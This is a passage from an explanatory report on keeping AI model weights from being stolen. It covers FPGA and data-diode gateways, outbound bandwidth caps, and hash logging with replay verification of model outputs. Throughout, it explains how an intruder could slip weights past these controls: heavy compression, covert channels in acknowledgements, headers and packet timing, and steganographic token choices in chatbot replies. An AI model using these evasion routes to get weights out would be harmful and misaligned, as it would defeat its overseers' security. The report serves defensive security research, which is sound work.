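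Trusting a circuit requires trusting the tools that produce it. Dahlstrom and Taylor write their parsers as software and convert them into circuits using high-level synthesis, so that programmers without hardware experience can do the work. They then simulate the circuit with the software's own tests. These tests cover only selected cases, so they could miss a conversion error that makes the circuit differ from the reviewed code. The US National Security Agency (NSA) and military laboratories treat FPGA assurance as a separate discipline, and NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2024) collects best practices for the first level of assurance.

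The circuit also has to stay fixed. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021), a paper on industrial control systems, argues that FPGAs are good candidates for secure checkpoints on the assumption that an attacker has no physical access to them and cannot update them remotely. Dahlstrom and Taylor's appliance, by contrast, has a third network port through which its owner can load new circuits while it runs. This is convenient in a factory or a vehicle, but a gateway protecting a model's weights would be safer without it, with two engineers sent to the device whenever the format changes.

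The main alternative to an FPGA gateway is a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor. NVIDIA's BlueField-3, for example, has 16 Arm processor cores and runs Linux. Cloud companies already buy such cards in large numbers to take networking and storage work off the main processor. Ordinary programmers can write rules for them, operators can update thousands of them over the network, and their built-in circuits handle encryption at high speed. Because a DPU is separate from the host's processor, an operator can configure it to refuse changes from the host, so that an intruder who controls the host does not automatically control the card's rules.

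A DPU is therefore much easier to deploy than a custom FPGA gateway, but it has an operating system, drivers, management software and the manufacturer's firmware, and a flaw in any of them could disable the filter. A DPU also fails Anderson's requirement that people can analyse the whole mechanism. An operator could reasonably use DPUs at the servers to restrict destinations and keep records, and reserve the FPGA for the boundary, where the limit on outgoing data must hold even if the software inside the boundary has failed.

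Some FPGA chips also contain ordinary processor cores, and a gateway that sends its traffic through those cores has the same weakness as a DPU. Dahlstrom and Taylor's device has a single FPGA between its two network ports and runs no software.

### Guards between military networks

Armed forces have long needed to pass selected messages between networks of different secrecy. They check the messages with a device called a guard, which is part of a wider arrangement called a cross-domain solution. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2025) describes a cross-domain solution as a way to connect networks with different security policies and levels of trust. Adam (2024), in *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a US Defense Department presentation, contrasts it with a firewall, which joins networks at the same security level. A cross-domain solution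 joins networks at different levels, lets through only a few services, such as e-mail and file transfer, filters their content and never forwards packets directly. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Rule 9* requires the cross-domain approach for systems that exchange data outside their own security domain.

Using FPGAs to check content in such systems is often called hardsec. A small circuit cannot easily parse a complicated document, so software first converts the document into a simple format, and an FPGA then verifies the result. Glasswall's *Boost your Hardsec deployments with turbocharged, zero-trust CDR file protection*, a post by a company that sells the conversion software, traces this "transform and verify" method to a UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) design pattern for importing data. An attacker who takes over the conversion software still has to produce something the FPGA will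 accept.

The same split would work for a chatbot. Software inside the cluster would convert each reply to the four fields, the FPGA would verify and rebuild it, and software outside would turn it into a web page. Product teams could then change the web page without changing the FPGA's circuit.

Defence experience suggests that the gateway's operators would want to avoid changing its circuit. Adam says that any change to a US cross-domain solution has to undergo a laboratory security assessment. Building a new solution takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars, so he recommends buying or modifying an existing product where possible. He adds that using FPGAs for the solution can substantially reduce long-term costs for many weapon systems.

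The NSA runs the US testing programme and sets its requirements under a strategy called Raise the Bar. According to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*, the strategy covers every cross-domain solution that protects classified US government information or is for sale abroad. The NSA keeps the detailed standards on Intelink, a government network, so an AI company without government access could not download them.

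British guidance is more open. The NCSC previously issued 13 principles for judging cross-domain products, each describing protection against a type of attack (UKAuthority, *NCSC publishes principles for cross domain security*). In its new approach, *Cross domain approach and architecture* (May 2026), the NCSC rejects the idea that a single appliance can eliminate risk and asks organisations to design the whole route that data take. The approach is meant for any organisation that expects targeted attacks, including ones that combine several previously unknown flaws, and would suffer great harm from them. A developer guarding valuable weights fits that description well.

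Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* explains that the new approach treats the route as a pipeline of functions, each of which adds confidence in the data. The approach covers connections to services through APIs, the interfaces that programs use to call one another and that many customers use to reach AI models. The NCSC is phasing out its old patterns for importing and exporting data, although the 13 principles remain part of its assurance scheme for now. A product that advertises compliance with the old patterns may still be sound, but a new AI gateway should start from the 2026 guidance.

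### Data diodes and two one-way paths

Many cross-domain solutions contain data diodes. A diode gives a stronger guarantee than a parser because it has no circuit for the return direction, but it also breaks most network protocols. When a computer sends a file over the internet, the receiver normally acknowledges each part and requests any that are missing. No acknowledgement can return across a diode, so diodes commonly use UDP, which sends packets without waiting for confirmation. Isode, a software vendor, points out that basic diodes like this cannot guarantee delivery. The sender can add redundant data that lets the receiver reconstruct lost packets.

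Dahlstrom and Taylor make a data diode out of an FPGA. The outgoing circuit passes UDP packets and drops all others, while the incoming circuit drops everything. The incoming cable remains connected to the chip, so one-way flow depends on the bitstream. Someone who could load a different bitstream could open the return path, which is impossible with an optical diode.

Dahlstrom and Taylor also have a patented mechanism, the Turnstile, for confirming delivery. The receiver's acknowledgement stops at the FPGA, which generates a separate one for the sender. They maintain that no information crosses in the reverse direction, but the sender learns that the transfer succeeded. If the diode carries prompts into a cluster, a compromised server inside could vary its acknowledgements to signal to the outside. This covert channel would have very low bandwidth, but an operator who wants a strict one-way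 link should not use acknowledgements.

A single diode is enough when nobody outside needs a response. *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing* (Srinivasan and Vasu, 2026) proposes an AI terminal that runs its model on the device and receives data by one-way broadcast. The terminal has no return path to any outside network, so an intruder could not send the weights out over a network. However, the user has to be at the terminal, and anyone who takes it also gets the weights.

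A remote chatbot needs traffic in both directions, so the designer can give it two one-way paths, one for prompts coming in and one for replies going out, each with its own checker. The *Cross Domain Solution FAQ* from Owl Cyber Defense, which sells data diodes, lists hardware-enforced one-way transfer among the main requirements of Raise the Bar for data going to or from high-threat networks such as the internet. The two paths also allow a protocol break, in which each outside connection ends at the gateway and only the checked content crosses to a new connection on the other side. An attacker on the internet therefore never exchanges network packets directly with a machine that holds the weights.

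*Secure Cross-Domain Data Validation with Field Programmable Gate Arrays* (Cliche, Brock and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype with two such paths, one in each direction, between two virtual machines (isolated systems sharing one computer). On each path, the sending machine writes a JSON message into a block of memory inside the FPGA. A circuit parses the message and copies it to a second block, which the receiving machine can read. If the parser finds an error, the circuit drops the message and clears both blocks. Another circuit checks which processor core is making each request, so that neither machine can read or write the other's memory.

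With checking switched on, the prototype carried up to about 10 megabits per second. That would be enough for about 250 of the chatbot's five-kilobyte replies each second, although the tests used messages of at most 1,472 bytes. Cliche and colleagues used only valid messages in these tests, so they did not measure the design's resistance to attack. Both paths share one chip with the processors, and software called a hypervisor assigns each virtual machine to its core. A gateway for weights would be safer with a separate chip for each path. Four of the prototype's five developers work for Web Sensing, the company that sells Dahlstrom and Taylor's device. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded both projects.

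Two one-way paths give a weaker guarantee than a single diode, because an attacker can still send instructions to a compromised server inside a prompt and receive data inside a reply, as long as both fit their formats. With separate paths, each checker enforces only one format, and an error in one checker does not automatically open the other direction. Security against theft depends mostly on the outgoing checker and its meter.

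The separation also complicates the four-field format, because the outgoing checker needs the number of each waiting request. A third one-way link could carry those numbers from the incoming checker to the outgoing one. The numbers came from outside, so the link would reveal nothing about the weights.

### RAND's secure inference data centre

The most ambitious proposal using these methods is the inference-only data centre that RAND described in August 2026. The design aims for Security Level 5. It has to keep the weights, algorithms and users' data secret and prevent anyone from altering them.

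The partitions divide the system into realms, so breaking into one does not give an attacker the contents of the others. The design relies on data diodes and on formally verified protocols for messages between realms. Formal verification proves that a design has a stated property in every case covered by a mathematical model of the design. For a chatbot, a useful property would be that only messages in the reply format can leave the realm holding the weights. The proof would not cover leaks that the mathematical model omits, such as a radio signal from a badly shielded cable.

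RAND calls its method "concept-to-circuit". Engineers begin with the purpose of the site and carry the security requirements down to the individual circuits, including only the features that the purpose demands, instead of adding controls to an ordinary data centre. Comer and Young (2026) conclude in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* that adding controls to general-purpose systems "has limited upside". Their slides, from March, appear to describe the same project, and Comer works at RAND. The two used STPA, a safety engineering method that starts from the losses an organisation must avoid and derives the constraints that each part of the system must obey. They listed the steps of running a data centre, cut every step and feature they could, defined how the remaining controllers should behave, and repeated the process.

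Operators would have to give up a lot under these designs. Users would have to accept fixed software and restricted access, and they may have to wait for answers because the service tolerates delays and runs intermittently. The slides specify "no networking", but RAND's August report allows limited connectivity. The equipment is custom-built for one purpose, and very few people work on site.

These limits rule out a consumer chatbot, whose customers expect immediate answers and whose developer changes the software constantly. They would matter much less to an analyst who submits a batch of documents and collects the results the next morning. The limits also make the gateway easier to design. It can hold every reply until the checker has finished, and because fixed software rarely needs a new message format, engineers seldom have to verify the circuit again.

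## How low must an outbound bandwidth cap be?

An outbound bandwidth cap must be low enough that sending out a usable copy of the weights would take longer than the operator needs to notice the theft and stop it. For the one-terabyte chatbot model, a cap of about 32 kilobytes per second would make the theft take a year if the thief could not compress the weights. That much bandwidth is enough for a laboratory's own researchers but far too little for a mass public service.

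Format checks let through weights that an intruder has encoded as text. A bandwidth cap still works in that case because it depends only on how many bits leave, not on what they encode. If fewer bits have left than the weights contain, the weights cannot have left by that route, whatever the attacker did to the machines inside. The cap does not protect against traffic that bypasses the bit counter.

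Ryan Greenblatt described an early version of the idea in 2024, in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. He thought model weights might be much easier to secure than e-mails or source code because they are so large. He gave about a 25 percent chance that upload limits could cheaply force attackers to get past a data centre's physical security, and about a 60 percent chance to the weaker claim that compressing outputs and restricting uploads would be a useful line of defence. He warned that he was not a security expert.

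### The minimum time for a theft

The least time in which a thief can send out the weights is

T = S / (c × f × B)

Here S is the size of the weights in bytes, B is the cap in bytes per second, and c is the factor by which the thief can compress the weights before sending them. The fraction of the cap that the thief can fill with stolen data is f, since some of the traffic has to be real replies. With one terabyte of weights, a cap of one megabyte per second, fourfold compression and half the cap available for stolen data, T is 500,000 seconds, or nearly six days.

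The operator knows S and chooses B, but has to guess the other two. Redwood Research's post gives reasons to expect a low f. A thief would have to create a huge amount of fake traffic for a long time, or hide data in replies to real customers, who might notice that the answers had become worse. If f were 1 percent, the theft would take 100 times longer than if f were 100 percent. But nobody can guarantee that an intruder will stay below 1 percent, so an operator who wants the cap to hold against any attacker should set f to 100 percent.

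B also has to include every exit. If three sites hold the same model and each has its own cap, a thief with access to all three can send a third of the weights from each. S can be smaller than the file on disk, because a thief who already has an earlier version of the model may need only the differences.

### What different caps allow

Suppose the public chatbot runs on 100,000 GPUs, each generating 2,000 tokens per second across many customers. The service streams its replies, sending each token in its own message of about 200 bytes, including labels and addresses. Together the GPUs send 40 gigabytes per second, so the cap must be at least that high for the service to run. At that rate, one terabyte can leave in 25 seconds.

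Most of those 200 bytes are packaging. A 750-word reply has about 1,000 tokens and five kilobytes of text, or five bytes per token. If the service sent each reply whole, with negligible packaging, its traffic would fall to one gigabyte per second, and the theft would take 17 minutes.

To make the theft of one terabyte of weights last a year (31.5 million seconds), the operator has to cap outbound bandwidth at about 32 kilobytes per second. The table shows how the time shrinks if the thief compresses the weights, assuming the thief can use the whole cap.

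| Cap | Theft time, no compression | Compressed 16 times | Compressed 100 times | Five-kilobyte replies per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB/s | 17 minutes | 1 minute | 10 seconds | 17 billion |
| 32 kB/s | 1 year | 23 days | 4 days | 550,000 |
| 2 kB/s | 16 years | 1 year | 58 days | 35,000 |
| 320 bytes/s | 99 years | 6 years | 1 year | 5,500 |

A cap of 32 kilobytes per second would let a laboratory give each of its 2,000 staff 275 full replies a day. A public service that gave ten million users one reply each per day would need 18 times that bandwidth.

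Even the laboratory would have to keep most of the model's output inside the data centre. If all 100,000 GPUs were busy with research, only about one token in 32,000 could leave as plain text. Much of the output is of no use outside, so this limit is less restrictive than it sounds. Redwood Research's post points out that a model's intermediate reasoning can usually stay inside. When a model writes several answers and software picks the best, the rejected ones can stay too. Researchers who use the model heavily could work on servers next to it, behind an additional bandwidth limit.

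### A rate and a budget

Network equipment usually enforces a rate limit with a token bucket. These tokens are permissions to send data, not language-model tokens, so "credits" is a clearer word here. The bucket gains r credits per second, up to a maximum of b, and sending one byte uses one credit. The gateway delays or discards any message that needs more credits than the bucket holds, so it sends at most b + r × t bytes in any period of t seconds.

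With r at 32,000 and b at one million, the bucket fills after about half a minute with no outbound traffic. The gateway could then send 200 replies at once, followed by about six per second. The bucket suits people, who tend to send requests in bursts, and it is simple enough to build from a counter, a clock and a comparison.

A rate limit alone does not cap the total amount of data that leaves. An intruder who stays for a year at 32 kilobytes per second gets the whole terabyte of uncompressed weights, and the rate cannot be much lower if researchers need it during working hours. The gateway therefore also needs a cumulative budget, tracked by a second counter that only goes down. Researchers who filled the link for eight hours a day on 250 days a year would send about 230 gigabytes. A yearly budget of that size would limit an intruder to less than a quarter of the weights per year, even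 if they also used the link on nights and weekends.

An outbound data budget also needs a rate limit to give defenders time to respond. Without one, an intruder could use the whole budget in minutes, before anyone noticed. The budget still limits the loss if the defenders never respond.

A single budget should cover the whole period in which the model must stay secret. If the budget resets every year, an intruder can collect another share of the weights each time. The counter must also keep its value when the power fails, or an attacker could refill the budget by restarting the gateway. A gateway that fails closed blocks everything once the budget runs out, so an attacker could use up the budget to stop the service. Someone must therefore be able to grant more bandwidth, and that authority needs as much protection as the weights.

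Redwood Research's post suggests several ways to make the count hard to falsify. The outgoing cable could be physically incapable of a high rate, so theft would be slow even if all monitoring failed. Optical splitters could copy the signal to several independent counters. Some of these counters could be made with a different manufacturing process, to avoid a shared hidden flaw, and could show their totals on an attached screen, with no network connection. The post also warns that the timing of messages can carry information that byte counters don't measure.

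### Making replies smaller

Greenblatt hoped that even a public service might fit under an outbound limit smaller than the weights over a model's whole lifetime. Under a common rule of thumb called Chinchilla scaling, a developer trains a model on about 20 tokens for each parameter (each number in the weights). If the model were going to generate vastly more tokens than it was trained on, the developer would probably do better to spend more on training and sell a better model. He therefore expected a laboratory's best model to generate at most 10 to 100 times as many tokens as were used to train it, and perhaps far fewer. Customers' prompts do not count towards the limit because they are inbound.

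Greenblatt tested this on an imagined GPT-6 with 100 terabytes of weights that writes a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of eight billion people. If each token takes up 0.1 bits after compression, the books total ten terabytes, a tenth of the size of the weights. That assumption was optimistic. Compression got below one bit per token in a small experiment by his colleague Fabien Roger, but Greenblatt thought 0.1 bits unlikely without further measures. At one bit per token, the books would take up as much space as the weights.

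The running example is much less favourable. The chatbot's GPUs would generate about six quadrillion tokens a year. Even at 0.1 bits per token, that output would be 79 times the size of its one-terabyte model. Greenblatt called the ratio of generated tokens to parameters the main uncertainty in his proposal, and expected it to be worse for the cheaper models that companies serve in bulk.

The compression scheme puts a weaker model, which the operator can accept losing, on both sides of the gateway. For each position in the reply, the weak model predicts the probability of every possible next token. The sender then encodes the actual tokens with arithmetic coding, which uses fewer bits for more probable tokens. A token with a probability of one half takes about one bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten. The receiver runs the same weak model to get the same predictions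 and uses them to recover the exact text.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, April 2026) measured how much such methods can shrink text. Two of the five researchers work at Anthropic, and Rinberg referred back to Greenblatt's post when introducing the work online. Ordinary file compression shrinks text to about a third of its size, and earlier work with language models had reached about a tenth on text such as Wikipedia. Rinberg and colleagues gave a model small add-ons trained on particular subjects, which halved the compressed size compared with the same model without them.

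Giving up exact copying saved more bandwidth. A chatbot's customer needs a good answer and never sees the model's first wording, so the strong model can rewrite its reply more concisely before the sender compresses it. This cut the size to between 3 and 4 percent of the original. Selecting the most compressible of several answers did not lower quality on one coding test and one mathematics test.

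Their most extreme method resembles the game Twenty Questions. The weak model, Claude Haiku, drafts an answer and asks ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether its third step is correct. The strong model, Claude Opus, answers them, and Haiku revises its draft. Only the ten answers have to cross the gateway, because the inner data centre can run its own copy of Haiku to work out the questions. The answers take up ten bits, which is between 0.06 and 0.4 percent of the size of a full Opus reply.

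The gain in quality is much less impressive than the reduction in size. On problems that Haiku got wrong and a stronger model got right, this method corrected 23 to 72 percent of the answers on the easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on the harder ones. Rinberg and colleagues also ran a control in which Haiku answered its own questions, without information from Opus. Haiku then corrected 19 percent on a set of school mathematics problems, against 23 percent with help from Opus, and 11 percent on a harder mathematics competition, against 7 percent with help. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from letting Haiku think for longer. The researchers propose trying the ten questions first, then using a compressed rewrite or the full compressed reply if the result is not good enough.

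Sending every public chatbot reply as a compressed rewrite at 3 percent of its original size would reduce the traffic from one gigabyte to 30 megabytes per second. Stealing one terabyte would then take about nine hours instead of 17 minutes. If ten bits were enough for every reply, the traffic would be 250 kilobytes per second and the theft would take 46 days. That rate is still eight times the one-year cap, and it excludes the labels that match each answer to its request. The four-field format in the earlier example has seven bytes (56 bits) of labels, more than five times the size of a ten-bit answer. Redwood Research's post proposes sending many replies in one batch under a single short label.

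Compression also prevents a circuit at the gateway from checking whether the output is valid text, because well-compressed text looks random. An intruder could therefore send compressed weights in its place. A second checker could examine the text after the outer data centre has decompressed it, but by then the data have crossed the capped link. Compression would therefore remove part of the benefit of format checks for an operator who relied on them to justify a low f, while an operator who had assumed an f of 1 would lose nothing and could lower the cap.

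### Making the stolen copy smaller

The thief can use compression too. Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, but they need the compressed model to run fast. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) observes that a thief does not need this speed. The thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with further training on other machines.

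Under that assumption, Brown and colleagues report compression of 16 to 100 times with little loss, compared with about four times for methods meant for everyday use. They estimate that this would shorten a theft from months to days. In their clearest test, they reduced a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, a factor of about 14, which they round up to 16. After the repair, which used a billion tokens (about 0.01 percent of the model's original training data), its accuracy on a broad multiple-choice exam was only 1.6 percent lower.

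The evidence for higher factors is weaker. The researchers suggest that Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, might shrink 160 times, but they base this on how closely the compressed weights match the originals and do not show that the repaired model still works well. Their results also suggest that larger models are easier to compress, which would be a problem for operators because the most valuable models are also the largest. Nobody has published such a test on a frontier model, so c remains the least certain number in the formula.

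A shorter theft also gives the defenders fewer chances to catch it. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed probability p of detection each day, so a theft lasting T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. If p is 1 percent, a theft that takes a year succeeds less than 3 percent of the time. If the thief compresses the weights 16-fold, the theft takes 23 days and succeeds about 80 percent of the time. With 100-fold compression, it takes under four days and succeeds 96 percent of the time.

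Compression weakens even very strict limits. RAND's SL4 limit of 5 percent of the weights' size per year comes to 1.6 kilobytes per second for a one-terabyte model. Stealing the weights at that rate would take 20 years without compression, 15 months if they were compressed by a factor of 16, and 73 days at a factor of 100. To make theft impossible, the total data allowed out for as long as the model must stay secret has to be less than the smallest copy worth stealing, which is ten gigabytes at a factor of 100.

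A thief might also train a smaller imitation inside the data centre and send that out instead. According to Redwood Research's post, this would be hard to hide because the training would occupy many GPUs for a while.

Operators can try to make the weights harder to steal in pieces. Many of the units in a model can change places without affecting its answers. If the operator shuffles them regularly, pieces copied before and after a shuffle don't fit together. The thief must then either send more data or put the units back into a standard order before sending anything, which requires more activity inside the data centre. Brown and colleagues tested this defence, along with training models to be harder to compress and hiding a mark of ownership in the weights. They found the hidden mark the most attractive because it takes few resources and is fairly robust, but it only helps to identify a model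 after someone has stolen it.

Serving pictures, speech or video requires a higher cap than serving text, which makes the operator's problem worse. One minute of video at five megabits per second contains as much data as 7,500 text replies, and would take about 20 minutes to send under a cap of 32 kilobytes per second.

### The cap in the SL5 draft

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues calls for a hardware limit on each Weight Enclave's outbound bandwidth that would hold even if every other defence failed and nobody detected the attempt to steal the weights. It does not yet set a figure, which would depend on the size of the model and the organisation's threat model.

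They state openly that the rule assumes the protected models are much larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary, and they say an organisation needs other controls where this is false. The assumption is reasonable for their main use case, a laboratory close to automating its own AI research, where most of a model's value comes from work inside the company. It fails for the public chatbot, which sends out as much data as its own weights contain every 25 seconds.

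A thief who got the weights past the cap would still have to get them out of the wider, isolated SL5 network. The cap therefore also guards against people and programs that have access to the wider network but not to the weights.

Thiergart and colleagues list several ways to save bandwidth. An organisation can move systems that need a lot of data into the enclave, although each addition gives an attacker more software to exploit next to the weights. It can remove the model's reasoning from its replies or combine many results into one summary before sending it. It can also have the protected model write only a high-level plan for an experiment and leave less capable models outside the enclave to carry it out. The last method could save the most, because a plan of a few pages can replace thousands of commands.

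The cap most severely restricts training across several sites. Each enclave must lie within a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Sites training one model together regularly exchange gradients, which contain one number for each weight and are therefore about as large as the model. At 32 kilobytes per second, a one-terabyte exchange would take about a year, while ordinary training exchanges gradients every few seconds.

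Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may make training across sites infeasible, or at least require very different methods. They speculate that sites could, for example, train by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and exchange gradients by disk once a day. A one-terabyte disk sent each day would carry about 360 times as much data as the capped link, so the safeguards on the disks would matter as much as the cap itself.

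The draft includes a request for evidence on whether encrypted long-distance links could ever be safe enough against a state, since the rule might be relaxed if they could. For now, the rule favours companies that can fit a whole training run into one very large site.

### Anthropic's egress controls

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the third level of its own safety scale, and announced that it had "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" around the systems that hold its weights. These controls limit the rate of outgoing traffic, and security systems can block a flow that uses an unusual amount of bandwidth. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make it very difficult to steal the weights before someone noticed, which implies that they were not yet that low.

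The longer report published with the announcement describes more than 100 new security controls and singles this one out as experimental. Anthropic found that it had an immediate side benefit, because engineers have to find out where outgoing data go before they can limit them. The company also saw the control as preparation in case it has to keep weights on isolated networks. ASL-3 is a much more modest goal than SL5, because it does not aim to stop states that target the company specifically, or insiders who can get access to systems that process the weights.

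Anthropic's February 2026 risk report says that the controls make the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights more time-consuming and detectable". That does not guarantee that the total data leaving would be too little to reconstruct the weights. The report describes the limits as "network-level restrictions", but gives no figure for them and does not say whether dedicated hardware enforces them. It also says that Claude Opus 4.6 is available directly from Anthropic and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a cumulative budget would have to count the traffic from all four.

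Anthropic has since considered the stricter option, isolated networks. Its archive page *Previous goals* describes a project to simulate them at very small scale, with a few limited remote connections, and find out how much they would slow the company's work. In May 2026 the company postponed the first phase from May to September and said that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

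Anthropic's position had shifted by 19 October 2026, when it updated its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. The company reports that it has built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure the lost productivity, but it gives no results. It did not focus on the physical security that such a network would need. It has begun to put some of the necessary controls into production and plans to run inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future".

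## How can outputs be checked after they leave?

An operator can check outputs after they leave by keeping a tamper-evident record of every message and later recomputing a random sample on a separate machine. If the recomputed reply differs from the one sent, someone may have hidden data in it. Researchers have tested the recomputation on small and medium-sized open models, but the hardware that would make the record trustworthy exists only as a specification.

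This approach suits services that are too busy for a low bandwidth cap, such as the public chatbot in the earlier example. Such a service sends so much text that an intruder could hide the weights in it by choosing words that encode the stolen data but still read like an ordinary answer. Hiding data in innocent-looking content is called steganography. A filter that flags odd text catches clumsy attempts, but *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a capable attacker can keep every sentence natural.

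### Committing to every message

A cryptographic hash function turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint called a hash, which is 32 bytes long in the common SHA-256 standard. The same data always produce the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different message with the same hash. If a gateway hashes each outgoing message and gives the hash to someone else, the operator can keep the text private for months but cannot substitute a different text later, because its hash would not match.

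*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) specifies a "Secure Gateway Device" based on this idea. The device is meant for international agreements on AI, under which an inspector who does not trust a data centre's operator would want evidence that the data centre ran only the work the operator declared. A company worried about intruders could use the same design with its own security team as the inspector.

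The inspector stores the hashes and the operator stores the messages. When the inspector picks a hash, the operator has to send the matching messages to a secure facility, which recomputes them. The inspector learns whether the results match but never sees the text.

The two sides also have to agree on how much traffic each hash covers. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets of one token each, and the operator sends a 120-token reply followed by a 70-token reply. The first hash then covers the whole first reply and 30 tokens of the second, so the operator must record where each reply was divided. Hashing every packet separately makes each check small but produces a huge number of hashes. If one hash covered a month of traffic, a single check would require recomputing the whole month's work.

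Hashing too little at a time also endangers privacy. A model has about 200,000 possible tokens, so an inspector who receives the hash of a single token in a standard wrapper can hash every possibility and see which one matches. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialised chip could guess meaningful sequences of fewer than seven tokens within a month. Hashing 100 packets together would prevent this.

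### Inside the Secure Gateway Device

The device sits between the server that handles TLS and the cluster's internal network, where it can read the traffic. It hashes only the payload (the message itself), so an intruder could still hide data in the headers. The computer that opens a connection freely chooses some header values, such as a port number and the number from which it starts counting bytes. At 1,000 connections per second, even one freely chosen bit per connection could carry out about 10 megabytes a day.

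An active warden inside the device removes these choices by rewriting and re-timing the traffic. The name comes from a puzzle Gustavus Simmons described in the 1980s, in which two prisoners plan an escape in letters that a warden reads. An active warden also rewrites the letters. Researchers had built active wardens in software by 2003, and a 2020 version ran on network switches at 100 gigabits per second.

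The warden sets header fields that have no function, such as padding, to zero. Other fields, such as a connection's starting sequence number, have to stay unpredictable, because an outsider who could guess that number might be able to insert packets into the connection. The warden replaces these values with random ones and keeps a table of the originals so it can translate the replies back.

Whoever supplies the random values could encode a message in them, so the operator and the inspector generate them together in a coin-flip protocol. Each side's device picks a secret number and commits to it. The devices then reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits match and 1 where they differ. If the operator picked 1011 and the inspector 0110, the result is 1101. Neither side could see the other's number before committing, so the result is random as long as at least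 one of them chose randomly. The devices prepare long lists of these values in advance, and the warden uses them in strict order. A side that disliked a list could refuse to reveal its numbers, but the other side would notice.

The gaps between packets can carry a message too, so the warden stores arriving packets and sends them out on a fixed schedule. It also generates a new light signal, which removes any message hidden in the physical properties of the old one.

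A separate processor hashes the payloads and sends the hashes to the inspector over their own optical fibre. On the way, the hashes pass through a second re-timing stage, which the operator controls, so that the hash processor cannot signal to the inspector by varying when it sends them.

### Why no processor needs the trust of both sides

The hash processor reads every reply that leaves the data centre. The inspector needs assurance that it computes the hashes correctly, and the operator needs assurance that it doesn't leak the replies. A chip that both sides trusted would solve this, but rival states would struggle to agree on one. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which concluded that no single technique for checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

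Their design instead lets each side check the other's processors. It uses passive optical splitters, pieces of glass that divide the light in a fibre into two copies. A splitter has no software to attack. Optical isolators, which let light through in only one direction, stop the side that receives one copy from interfering with the other.

The operator puts a splitter on the fibre that carries the hashes. It already has the messages, so it can compute the hashes itself and confirm that the fibre carries nothing else. The inspector puts a splitter after the operator's re-timing stage to see whether any hash has changed. Both sides watch the warden's output and compare the header values with their shared list.

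These checks work because each component has only one correct output. A message has one hash, and the list has one next number, so any other output from a processor is detectable. The splitters reveal cheating but do not block it, so an agreement would have to specify what happens when the two sides' records differ. A company that uses the device only against intruders could drop the coin flips and splitters, although independent checks would still help if an attacker took over one of the processors.

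Nobody has built the device, but Cankaya and colleagues have simulated it in Python. The simulation ran at about 39 megabits per second, roughly 2,500 times slower than a single 100-gigabit link. Most of the parts are better proven; stock exchanges, for example, use FPGA-based taps to timestamp trades. The team suggests building a demonstration with one inference server, one FPGA gateway and one verification server, then having outside specialists attack it. The design covers only the tapped cables, so the site would need separate protection against data leaving by other routes, such as radio emissions.

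### Replaying a reply

A hash shows which reply left the gateway, but not whether the model produced it. If an intruder alters a reply before it reaches the gateway, the gateway hashes the altered version. Replay verification addresses this by running the recorded request again and checking that the recorded output is the one the model would have produced.

Outputs can be checked even though chatbots choose their words partly at random, because the random numbers come from a formula that starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Suppose the model gives "sat" a probability of 60 percent, "slept" 30 percent and "ran" 10 percent. The sampler, the code that picks the token, assigns "sat" the range from 0 to 0.6, "slept" the range from 0.6 to 0.9, and "ran" the rest. If the seed produces 0.72, the only correct choice is "slept". An intruder who writes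 "sat" to encode a bit leaves a mismatch that a verifier can find.

In the design by Rinberg and colleagues, the server that handles customers' requests logs each prompt and reply, along with the seed and the model version. An isolated verification server draws a random sample from the log and checks it with a trusted copy of the model. It feeds in the prompt and the recorded reply together, gets the probabilities for every position in one pass, and compares each recorded token with the one that those probabilities and the seed would produce. This is faster than generating the reply again, and one harmless mismatch does not change the context for the tokens after it.

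Harmless mismatches occur because computers round numbers. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum, and the order a GPU uses depends partly on how many requests it processes together. The resulting small differences in probabilities don't matter when the seed produces 0.72, which is far from any boundary. But if the seed produces 0.5999, one run may choose "sat" and another "slept". The verifier has to accept both, so an intruder can use the choice between them to send one bit.

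Rinberg and colleagues used this reasoning to limit how much hidden information any attacker could send, whatever the encoding. If the verifier would accept only one token at a position, that position carries no hidden information. A choice between two acceptable tokens can carry one bit, and a choice among eight can carry three. The verifier scores each token by how likely the seed was to produce it, allowing for small rounding errors. It labels a low-scoring token "suspicious" if the model ranked that token near the top, and "dangerous" otherwise.

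They tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, on 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations and replies of up to 500 tokens. They drew tokens at random, as a normal chatbot does, using fixed seeds. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the verifier cut the hidden capacity to less than 0.5 percent of what an attacker would have if they could pick any token freely. That would make a theft at least 200 times slower. The paper is inconsistent about the false-positive rate, the share of honest tokens wrongly flagged, which is below 1 percent in the abstract but 0.01 percent in the list of contributions. Cankaya and colleagues use the lower figure.

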